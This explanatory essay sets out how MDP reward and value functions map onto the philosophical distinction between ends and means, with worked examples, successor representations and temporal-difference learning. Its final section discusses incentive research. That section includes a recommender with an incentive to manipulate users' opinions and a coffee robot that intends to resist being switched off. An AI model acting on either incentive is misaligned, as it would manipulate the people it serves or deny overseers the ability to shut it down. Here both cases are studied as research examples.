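# How value functions in Markov decision processes represent terminal and instrumental value

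## What do reward, value, means and ends refer to here?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world that responds partly by chance. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard way to set up a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most methods in that field estimate a value function, which gives each situation a number equal to the reward the agent can expect from then on.

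Philosophers have long distinguished ends, which are good for their own sake, from means, which are good for what they lead to. A value function combines both kinds of value in a single number. A state can have a high value because it is rewarding, because it leads to rewarding states, or for both reasons.

### The parts of the model

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose someone at home wants fresh bread. The states are being at home, queueing at the bakery, eating bread, and finding the bread sold out. The actions are walking and staying put, and the transition probabilities include an even chance that the bread lasts until the person's turn. The reward function, R(s), assigns a number to being in a state, regardless of what follows: 10 for eating, −1 for queueing, which is dull, and 0 for the rest. The episode ends when the person eats the bread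 or finds it sold out.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on how the modeller describes states. A state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if the bakery tends to sell out by ten, the state has to include the time of day.

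A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each available action. "Walk to the bakery whenever at home" and "never leave the house" are both policies.

The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a lucky trip (home, queue, bread) has a return of 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2, and an unlucky one (home, queue, sign) has a return of −0.9. With γ = 0, only the present step's reward would count. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

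The value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Being at home is worth 3.15 under the walking policy, the average of 7.2 and −0.9, and 0 under the policy of never leaving the house. V* is the value under the best policy. Walking is better than staying, so V* of being at home is 3.15. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Staying at home for one step and then walking has an action value of 0.9 × 3.15, or about 2.84.

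The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these numbers together:

V(s) = R(s) + γ·E[V(next state)]

E is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the queue, the equation gives −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The part that comes from later states, here 4.5, is called the continuation value. This term carries value back from the bread to the queue and from the queue to the front door.

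Authors differ over when the reward arrives. Sutton and Barto let it arrive one step later, together with the next state, so the state that ends an episode always has a value of zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) attaches the reward to the state itself, as does the equation above, so a final state's value is exactly its own reward. That paper also judges a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, whereas Sutton and Barto mostly use a discounted sum. Under the average-reward criterion, a state's value measures how far the rewards from that state onward exceed the long-run average. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Value Functions* (2025), define total, discounted and average-based versions, all of which take into account later rewards as well as the immediate one.

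### Ends and means among philosophers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) draws the distinction by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The questions have to end at something that is good for its own sake, and the earlier things in the chain derive their goodness from it.

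The philosopher Monroe Beardsley, developing a theme of John Dewey's, argued that all value is instrumental, so the chain of means and ends need not stop at something valuable in itself. In an MDP, the chain stops at the reward function R, which the modeller specifies without having to justify it. This is convenient, but it doesn't show that Beardsley was wrong.

Writers on AI safety usually say "terminal" for what someone wants for its own sake and "instrumental" for what someone wants for what it leads to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a man who wants chocolate and pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. He still wants chocolate, but he no longer wants the keys because he wanted them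 only when he believed they would help him get it.

One thing can have both kinds of value. Health is pleasant, and it also lets a person work and travel. A thing can also be good in itself but bad for what it leads to. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that the pleasures of food and drink seem bad only because they bring pain and deprive us of later pleasures.

"Intrinsic value" is the traditional name for the value a thing has for its own sake. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983, argues that philosophers have confused two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between value that comes from a thing's own nature and value that comes from its relations to something else. Her example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake because of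 the part it plays in their lives. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone may treasure it as an end even though its value depends on its history, which an identical pen would lack. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, write that "There are final values that are not intrinsic," where "final" is Korsgaard's word for what AI safety writers call terminal.

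A reward function R represents only the first contrast. A modeller can assign reward to owning Lincoln's pen as easily as to feeling pleasure, as long as the state records which pen it is. R specifies how large the reward is, but not why it is given.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts Korsgaard's two contrasts but amends both, and two of her examples further test the MDP model. She points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. MDPs allow for this because the true value function is a fact about the model, while an agent's estimate of it may be wrong. Her other example fits less well. Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, neither for its own sake nor only for its effects. The Bellman equation divides value into present reward and the value of what comes later, and Rudolph's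 attitude matches neither. A modeller would have to give the ring its own reward, which would leave out the fact that its value derives from the marriage.

### Reward for ends, value for both together

The reward function is usually read as representing terminal goals. The value function gives each state's own reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards, so it combines terminal and instrumental worth. Marklund and colleagues adopt this reading, in which r represents a person's terminal goals and value represents anticipated reward. Sutton and Barto similarly treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of rewards. Values still guide the choice of actions, since the action with the best immediate reward may lead to low rewards later.

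A small grid world in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows both cases. An agent moves at random over 25 squares and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Square A gives a reward of 10 and then sends the agent to the bottom of the grid, where bumps are likely. Square B gives 5 and sends it to a square where bumps are less likely. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 8.8, which is less than its reward, and B has a value of 5.3, which is more. A is therefore like the pleasures in the *Protagoras*, good in itself but somewhat harmful in its consequences, while B is good in itself and in its consequences.

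The translation also clears up a puzzle in Yudkowsky's essay. Someone wants to save his sister's life as an end, but would not do it if her survival caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, which might seem to make her life only a means. Yudkowsky's formal sketch cannot separate the two events because actions in it lead directly to complete outcomes, which lead to nothing further. In an MDP, one state can lead to another, so the sister's survival keeps its full reward and the black hole appears as a huge negative continuation value.

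His sketch has one safeguard that an MDP lacks. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions, so a program could treat them as different data types and report an error if someone substituted one for the other. In an MDP, R and V are both functions from states to numbers, so a designer could write V, or part of V, in place of R without breaking any rule of the notation.

Adding up values across states is another easy mistake. On the lucky trip to the bakery, the three states have values of 3.15, 3.5 and 10, which sum to 16.65, although the trip contains one loaf with a reward of 10. The sum has no useful meaning because instrumental values can count the same good several times, a point made in *terminal vs instrumental*, a short entry on the LessWrong forum.

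In the standard example, chess, Sutton and Barto give a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every unfinished position. Without discounting, the value of a position is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Suppose a player would win 60 percent of the time and lose 20 percent with her queen, but win 20 percent and lose 60 percent without it. The position is worth 0.4 with the queen and −0.4 without it, so the queen adds 0.8 to the value but nothing to the reward. In a position where giving up the queen forces checkmate, keeping it adds nothing to the value and may lower it.

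So in chess, the agent gets a reward for winning, while keeping the queen only has value. Sutton and Barto want designers to keep to this division, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. They suggest that a designer who knows queens matter put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimate.

The translation works only if one specifies whose ends R represents. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, in *Terminal Value*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a simple chess program that maximises the worth of its pieces three turns ahead. They call piece worth an instrumental value that serves the program's "implicit terminal value" of winning. But if the program maximises piece worth, then piece worth is its reward, and winning is its programmers' aim. The entry excludes the makers' purposes from a system's terminal values,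 so the example seems inconsistent with that rule. Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem by writing r for what the person wants for its own sake and r̂ for the reward function that the agent optimises in its place. Whether every end can be expressed as a reward function is disputed.

### Three clashes of words

A terminal state ends an episode, but it need not be anyone's terminal goal. A chess game ends, for example, when the agent is checkmated. An episode can also continue after the agent reaches a terminal goal. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, the state labeled "terminal goal" gives a large reward, after which the agent moves to an ordinary state and the process continues. When the task is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the agent may receive a reward for each step the pole stays up, and only failure ends the episode.

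"Terminal value" has an established meaning in finance that is close to the opposite of its philosophical one. An analyst forecasts a company's cash flows for a few years, then adds a lump sum, called the terminal value, for all later cash flows, usually assuming steady growth. In MDP terms, this is a continuation value, because it consists entirely of what comes later. In control theory, a terminal value is the value of any variable at the final time. In both fields, "terminal" refers to a point in time and doesn't imply that anyone wants the thing for its own sake.

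"Intrinsic reward" in machine learning is often a bonus for useful behaviour, such as visiting unfamiliar states, added to the reward for the task. Designers add it because a system that explores is more likely to find the task's reward, so exploring is a means in the philosopher's sense. Once the bonus is part of R, however, it counts the same as any other reward, and exploring becomes an end for a system that maximises the total.

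## How does a state get value from what it leads to?

Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can wait or go on. If it goes on, it enters a room with a key, then a room with a chest, and then the episode ends. The agent has a choice only in the hall. The discount factor is 0.9. The chest room has a reward of 10, and the hall, the key room and the end have a reward of 0.

The values are easiest to work out backward, starting from the chest. The episode ends after the chest, so the chest is worth only its own reward, 10. The key room is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent's policy is to keep going, the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent gets no reward in the hall or the key room, so all the value of those two states is instrumental.

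Now give the key room a reward of 1, perhaps because the key is a beautiful object. The key room is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the hall is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The key room and the chest have the same value, but all of the chest's value is terminal and only a tenth of the key room's is. Subtracting R(s) from V(s) brings out the difference:

| State | Reward, R(s) | Continuation value | Value, V(s) |
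|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Key room | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Chest | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Anyone who knows R can easily do the subtraction. It is harder to say whether an observer who sees only values or choices could recover the split.

Continuation value also matches what people mean by instrumental value only roughly. It counts all the reward that comes after a state, even if that reward is the same kind the state itself gives. A comment under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* imagines an agent that cares only about eating and is half as confident of each further meal as of the one before. If a meal has a reward of 1, eating now is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. Half of that is continuation value, even though it comes entirely from meals, which the agent values for their own sake. Continuation value also doesn't measure what the agent would lose without the state, because that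 depends on what the alternative is.

### Which rewards the value comes from

The hall's continuation value of 9 lumps together what the key room contributes and what the chest contributes. To separate them, write the values of all the states as a list V, the rewards as a list R, and the transition probabilities under the policy as a table P. The Bellman equation for all the states at once is then

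V = R + γPV

where PV lists, for each state, the average value of the state that comes next. The V on the right can itself be replaced with R + γPV, and so on without end, which gives

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + γ³P³R + …

Each term gives the discounted rewards one step further ahead. In the order hall, key room, chest, the first term is (0, 1, 10), the rewards of the states themselves. The second is (0.9, 9, 0), the rewards one step ahead, discounted once. The third is (8.1, 0, 0), because only the hall has a reward two steps ahead. All later terms are zero, and the first three add up to (9, 10, 10).

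The series has a short form. Moving γPV to the left of the Bellman equation gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

just as 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for ordinary numbers between 0 and 1. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, derives the formula in this way, with reward on the current state.

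The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced it because he wanted a learning system to treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. Each row belongs to a starting state, and each entry is the expected number of visits to some state, with later visits discounted:

| Starting from | Visits to hall | Visits to key room | Visits to chest |
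|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Key room | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the hall's row by the rewards gives the hall a value of 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9. Of this, 0.9 comes from the key room and 8.1 from the chest.

With no discounting, the hall's row would be 1, 1, 1, an ordinary count of visits, and *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the table in that form. The discounted count of 0.81 visits can be read as a probability. If the trip has a 10 percent chance of breaking off before each step, an agent in the hall reaches the chest with probability 0.81. Millidge uses a similar correspondence to show that the successor representation is equivalent to personalised PageRank, which ranks web pages using an imaginary surfer who follows links and sometimes jumps back to a starting page. The probability of following another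 link corresponds to γ.

The table contains no rewards. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes value as a product of dynamics, which the table represents, and goals, which the reward function represents. If the agent learns that the chest is empty, it can keep the table, change the rewards to (0, 1, 0), and compute the new values (0.9, 1, 0) with one multiplication.

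This almost separates means from ends, but the table depends on the policy, and a good policy depends on the rewards. Suppose the chest turns out to be a trap with a reward of −10. The old table then gives the hall a value of 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, which is correct for an agent that keeps going. But the best policy is now to wait in the hall forever, which is worth 0, and that policy has quite different visit counts.

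The table also grows quickly with the number of states. Three rooms need nine entries, and a million states would need a trillion. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes the usual remedy, successor features, which predict how much of each of a few chosen features the agent will encounter. The predictions are then about features such as "gold" and "keys" instead of individual rooms.

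### What the split depends on

In the first table, the continuation column depends on the agent's policy, but the reward column does not. The hall is a means to the chest only if the agent eventually leaves it, so if the agent waits there forever, the hall is worth 0. If the agent tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to wait or go on, the hall is worth about 8.18, a little less than 9 because of the delays.

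These values also depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the key room is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the hall is worth 3. With no discounting, both are worth 11, more than the chest. The key room and the chest tie only when γ = 0.9. At any higher γ, the key room has more value than the chest, although its reward is ten times smaller.

The length of a time step also affects a state's value, though less obviously. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, let a step be any stage of decision-making, with no fixed duration, so the modeller decides where each step begins and ends. Adding an empty corridor between the key room and the chest lowers the key room's value from 10 to 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. The modeller can correct for this by raising γ so that two short steps discount as much as one long one. But no choice of γ can undo the effect of merging steps. If the modeller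 treats taking the key and opening the chest as one stage, that stage has a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and a continuation value of 0, so nine units that counted as instrumental value now count as terminal value, even though the building is the same.

Shorter steps shift value from present reward to continuation value. An hour in a pleasant garden is all present reward in a model with one-hour steps. With one-minute steps, only the first minute is present reward and the other 59 are continuation value, though we wouldn't normally call the first minute a means to the rest. So a statement such as "90 percent of this state's value is instrumental" has a definite meaning only once the modeller has chosen the step length.

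Finally, a state's value depends on whether reward is counted from the current state or the next one. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods in AI and neuroscience, counts from the next state. The hall is then worth 10, the key room 10, and the chest 0, because an agent at the chest has already collected its reward. The review's successor table also begins with the next state, so the hall's row is 0, 1, 0.9. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses the same count and writes the table as P(I − γP)⁻¹. Multiplying these values by γ gives 9, 9 and 0, the continuation values in the first table. A state's value under this convention is therefore, apart from a factor of γ, only the instrumental part of its value when counting starts from the current state. Both conventions lead to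 the same actions, but a claim about "the value of a goal state" is easy to misread without checking which one is in use.

### Value relative to an average

Some processes never end. Suppose the agent returns from the chest to the hall, finds the key and the chest restored, and repeats the loop forever. The total reward is then infinite under any policy that keeps repeating the loop, so totals cannot rank the states. Discounting makes the values finite, but with γ = 0.99 they are close together, at 363.3 for the hall, 367.0 for the key room and 369.7 for the chest, because nearly all of each value comes from the long future that the three states share.

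That shared part is easy to remove. One round takes three steps and brings 11 units of reward, so the long-run average, λ, is 11/3, or about 3.67 per step. An agent that got exactly the average at every step would have a discounted value of 3.67/(1 − 0.99), or about 366.7. Subtracting this leaves roughly −3.3, 0.3 and 3.0. Van Roy defines relative value, also known as bias, as what remains in the limit as γ approaches 1. Here the exact figures are −10/3, 1/3 and 3, and they satisfy a Bellman equation without a discount factor:

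V(s) = R(s) − λ + E[V(next state)]

For the key room, for instance, 1 − 3.67 + 3 = 0.33.

The hall has a negative relative value although nothing bad happens there, because it is the worst point of the round, with two steps to go before the big reward. Adding the same constant to every relative value leaves the equation true, so only differences between states are meaningful. An agent that starts at the chest leads one that starts in the hall by 10 units after one step, 9 after two and 0 after three, and the cycle then repeats. The average lead is 19/3, or about 6.33, which is the difference between their relative values. R still identifies the ends in this setting, but the rest of the value has no fixed zero, so one can say that a state is more useful than another but not that it has no instrumental value.

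In Van Roy's example of a cleaning robot, the robot's location has only instrumental value. The robot moves along a hallway of five cells, and at each step each cell has a 10 percent chance of a spill. The cost per step is the number of spills, so the robot's location affects the cost only through what the robot can clean. When the hallway is clean, the best policy sends the robot to the middle cell to wait. The two end cells have a lower relative value than the other three because a robot there may take longer to reach the next spill. The three inner cells have equal values because from any of them the robot will be in the middle one step later.

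### Why values should not be summed

In the version of the building that ends, the values 9, 10 and 10 add up to 29, although the building contains only 11 units of reward. The trip to the bakery had the same problem. The surplus arises because adding up the values counts each reward as many times as the total of its column in the successor table. The chest's column adds up to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71, so its reward of 10 contributes 27.1. The key room's column adds up to 1.9, so its reward of 1 contributes 1.9, which brings the sum to 29.

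The sum becomes a worse measure of the reward as the approach gets longer. Adding one more empty room in front of the hall raises the sum by 8.1, while the reward stays at 11. With enough empty rooms and little enough discounting, the sum could be arbitrarily large.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes reality as a web of causes and effects to explain the problem. Terminal value is usually local, so one can assess it from a single event, while instrumental value is nonlocal because it depends on the event's real or expected future. In the building, if someone steals the chest, the key room keeps its 1 but loses the other 9. Local amounts can be added because they belong to separate events, but nonlocal amounts overlap, as when the hall and the key room both get value from the same chest.

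Two kinds of total make sense. One is the sum of the rewards along a trip, which from the hall is 11 without discounting and 9 with it. The other is the value of the starting state, or an average of values if the agent may start in different places. The average doesn't count the same chest twice for one trip, because it describes a single trip with an uncertain start.

### How value travels backwards in learning

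All these calculations assume that someone knows the layout of the building. An agent without that knowledge can learn the values by walking through it. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate for each state and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R(s) + γV(next state) − V(s)]

The bracket contains the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better one that uses the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes.

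Suppose that all the estimates start at 0 and that α = 1, so the agent closes the whole gap each time:

| After | Hall | Key room | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Trip 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Trip 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

On the first trip, the agent leaves the hall while its estimate for the key room is still 0, so the hall's estimate stays at 0. The estimates for the key room and the chest rise to their own rewards, 1 and 10. On the second trip, the key room's estimate becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the hall's becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The chest's reward reaches the hall only on the third trip, because value moves back one room per trip. The rows of the table are the running totals of the series R + γPR + γ²P²R.

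When outcomes depend on chance, α = 1 would make the estimates jump with every lucky or unlucky trip, so designers choose a smaller α. With α = 0.5, the estimates after the first trip are 0.5 for the key room and 5 for the chest. On the second trip, the target for the key room is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the error is 5, and the new estimate is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. The estimates approach 9, 10 and 10 in the same way as before, but more slowly.

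Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* contrasts temporal-difference methods with Monte Carlo methods, which wait until the episode ends and then correct each estimate towards the return that actually followed. With a temporal-difference method, a driver who expects a 30-minute journey and then gets stuck in a traffic jam can revise the estimate of the journey time from the office while still in the jam, without waiting to get home. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

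An estimate of the next state's value can be a better guide to a state's value than the final result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrates this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. The player then reaches a new position that leads to this bad one, but happens to win. A method that uses only the final result would rate the new position as good. The temporal-difference method rates it as bad, because it led to a position that is usually bad. Sutton traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of each position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next.

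The method lets a means get its value from another means. The agent never has to connect the hall with the chest, because the hall leads to the key room and the key room already has a high estimate. However, the agent stores 10 for the key room without any record that 9 of it came from the chest. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) call such a stored number "cached" in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. If someone empties the chest and shows this to the agent at the chest itself, the estimate for the chest falls, but the hall and the key room keep their old values. With α = 1, the agent needs one more trip to correct the key room and a second to correct the hall.

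An agent can learn the successor table by the same rule, with visits in place of rewards. With α = 1, the hall's row is (1, 0, 0) after the first trip, (1, 0.9, 0) after the second, and (1, 0.9, 0.81) after the third. Russek and colleagues simulated such an agent exploring a maze at random, then repeatedly placed it at a spot with a reward, without letting it walk there. The agent immediately took the shortest path from the start to the reward. An agent with ordinary temporal-difference values did not, because it had learned nothing about the rooms along the way.

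The table can fail when a passage is blocked. Russek and colleagues showed an agent a new barrier only from the neighbouring square, and the agent still headed towards it from the start. Each row stores total visits, not individual steps, so the rows for earlier squares still included visits to places behind the barrier. An agent that stores P itself and recomputes the values before acting can cope with both changes, but it has to calculate far more. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a trade between flexibility and efficiency.

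### Is instrumental value only a shortcut?

Yudkowsky's formal sketch, in which each action leads straight to a complete outcome, contains no instrumental values. They appear only when the model includes events that lead to other events. If state B tends to lead to C however the agent reached B, a planner who wants C can first look for a suitable B, and then for an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans," and that a planner should discard it when B would not lead to C. For example, someone who wants to get into a car to drive to the supermarket would not tear off the door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a leaky abstraction, a programmers' term for a simplification that works until a detail it leaves out matters.

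Part of this carries over to MDPs. An agent could make the best choice without assigning a value to the key room. It could list every complete plan, such as "go on at once" or "wait twice and then go on," and choose the one with the highest expected return. This treats a whole plan as a single step, the extreme case of the merging that turned instrumental value into reward. However, two actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences to evaluate, whereas the Bellman equation needs one number per state.

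But the shortcut can hold without exceptions. Yudkowsky's condition is that B leads to C however the agent reached B, and the Markov property guarantees something very similar for every state, since the future depends only on the current state and action. If the model is right, V* is exact. Sitting in an intact car and sitting in a car without a door are different states, with different values. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with V* needs to look only one step ahead, because the action that looks best after one step is the best in the long run.

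The leak comes from giving different states the same name. Suppose half of all keys are broken, and an agent with a broken key goes straight to the end. A correct model has one state for having a working key, worth 10, and another for having a broken key, worth 1. A model with a single state called "has a key" gives it a value of 5.5, which is wrong for both kinds of key. Everyday means such as money, education or being in the car are similarly broad categories, so Yudkowsky's warning is sound for ordinary planning.

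Sutton and Barto say that solving the equations for V* exactly requires an agent that knows how the world works, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that the fastest computers of their time would need thousands of years to solve it. Most practical systems therefore use approximate values, which can leak even when the underlying V* does not.

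The word "purely" seems too strong. It fits a planner's stored estimates, but the value itself depends on what leads to what. That value exists whether or not anyone computes it, as Langton's example of penicillin before its discovery shows. Yudkowsky partly accepts this when he places instrumental values in the conditional probability function, the part of his sketch that links actions to their consequences.

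In an MDP, R stays the same however far a planner searches, and the number the planner uses where its search stops is an estimate of V. This answers a different doubt, raised by a reader of the essay, that a "terminal" value might be just the point at which a planner stops calculating. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead has to give numbers to unfinished positions, and the reader suggested that because the game never finishes for human beings, there might be only instrumental values. But the agent that circles forever through the hall, the key room and the chest never reaches a last state, and all its reward still comes from the key and the chest.

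## When is a state useful, and useful for what?

A state can have a high continuation value without being useful. Suppose a passenger is standing on a platform. Her train will arrive at the next step whatever she does, and being on it has a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, sitting on the bench and standing by the kiosk are each worth 9. All of that is continuation value, but neither helps to bring the train.

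If a modeller adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, each state's value rises by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. The agent's choices don't change, because it gets the extra 10 along every path. We can therefore learn little from a value of 10 until we know what the alternatives are worth.

This only works if the task never ends. In the building with the hall, the key room (reward 1) and the chest (reward 10), suppose the agent may wait in the hall as long as it likes and the episode ends after the chest. Going on at once is worth 9, and waiting forever is worth 0. If we add 2 to the reward of each room, going on is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 12 = 14.42, but waiting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is now to stay in the hall forever. The agent receives the constant at every step, so it collects more in a longer episode. A negative constant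 penalizes every step, and it can make an agent hurry to an exit it would otherwise avoid.

The choice changed because the end of an episode amounts to a state with a reward of 0 forever, and the modeller left that state out. If the agent also got 2 at every step after the end, going on would be worth 9 + 20 = 29, against 20 for waiting, and the agent would again choose to go on.

### Usefulness as a difference

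Reinforcement learning has a standard way to compare an action with the alternatives. The advantage of an action is

A(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

An action's advantage, Q* − V*, is never above zero, because V* is already the value of the best action. In the original building, going on has an action value of 9 and an advantage of 0. Waiting for one step and then going on has an action value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the delay gives it an advantage of −0.9. On the platform, every action has an advantage of 0, which is correct because nothing the passenger does makes a difference. Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task raises Q* and V* equally, so the advantage doesn't change.

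Advantage measures how much value a choice loses. To measure the value of a thing, such as a key, we can compare two states that differ only in whether the agent has it. Suppose the agent is standing at a locked door with the chest right behind it. This state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the key and 0 without it, if there is no other way in, so the key is worth 9. If the door is unlocked, both states are worth 9, so the key is worth nothing.

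The key's value also depends on how easily the agent could replace it. If the agent could fetch another key and be back at the door in two steps, being at the door without a key would be worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, so holding the key would add only 1.71. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains instrumental goals through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which a condition is necessary given a particular end. The key is necessary in this sense when there is no other way in, but most means are more like the replaceable key, which helps without being necessary.

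The value an agent loses by dropping two items isn't always the sum of what it would lose by dropping each one alone. For example, an agent with two keys loses nothing by dropping either one, but it loses 9 by dropping both.

### What the value function leaves out about causes

Suppose a robot has to cross a dusty carpet to reach the chest and always leaves footprints. A state with fresh footprints next to the chest has a high value because the robot is about to open the chest. The footprints don't help it do this. To check, we would compare that state with one in which the robot stands in the same place on a clean carpet. The robot never reaches such a state, so it can't learn the state's value from experience. Someone has to work out what would happen there, which requires reasoning about causes.

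Causal influence diagrams address such questions. They represent a situation as variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility, the quantity it maximises. A diagram can contain several decisions, but the definitions below assume only one, which in an MDP can be the choice of a whole policy.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give an example with two chains. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car:

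- setting the fire → insurance payment → Bob's utility
- setting the fire → destruction of Alice's car

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which applies to a variable X when the agent can influence its utility by way of X. The test is to let X alone respond as if the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else responds to the decision it actually made. If U is the agent's utility, there is an incentive on X when

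E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes before it decides.

Suppose Bob cares only about the payment, which gives him a utility of 10, so his best decision is to set the fire. If he sets it but only the payment is changed to what it would have been had he left the garage standing, his utility falls from 10 to 0, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the payment. He has no such incentive on the car, because changing only the car to the state it would have been in without the fire leaves his utility at 10.

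Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. A diagram allows an incentive if at least one choice of numbers would produce it, so a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For example, Bob would have no incentive on the payment if the insurer paid out regardless of the fire.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for instance with emotional posts that make clicks easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that a change of opinion no longer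 affects utility. The posts might still change opinions, but only as a side effect.

The user's original opinions also affect clicks, so the system would benefit if it could set them. Everitt and colleagues call this "value of control". The posts cannot change opinions the user already held, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. An earlier definition, the "intervention incentive", did not require that the agent could influence the variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised it for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about.

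Ward and colleagues define intention in a related way. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. Bob intends to get the insurance money, because leaving the garage alone would be as good as burning it if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to set the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

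This simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose someone walks to a shop for bread worth 5 and a newspaper worth 5, and the walk reduces the trip's value by 1, to 9. If she were sure to have bread at home, staying there would be worth only 5, so she would still go. By the simple test, she doesn't go for the bread. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes, none of them superfluous, that would make the other action at least as good if they were guaranteed. Having both bread and newspaper at home would be worth 10, more than the trip, so she intends to get both.

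An intention and an instrumental control incentive both require a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. But an incentive concerns a variable, such as whether a patient survives an operation, while an intention concerns a particular outcome, such as the patient surviving. If a surgical robot operates to save a patient who then dies, it influenced whether the patient survived but did not intend the death.

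Another of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed anyway. It also intends to get the coffee. The definition therefore distinguishes reasons from side effects, but not ends from means. Telling ends from means requires knowing which variable is the utility, just as it requires knowing R in an MDP.

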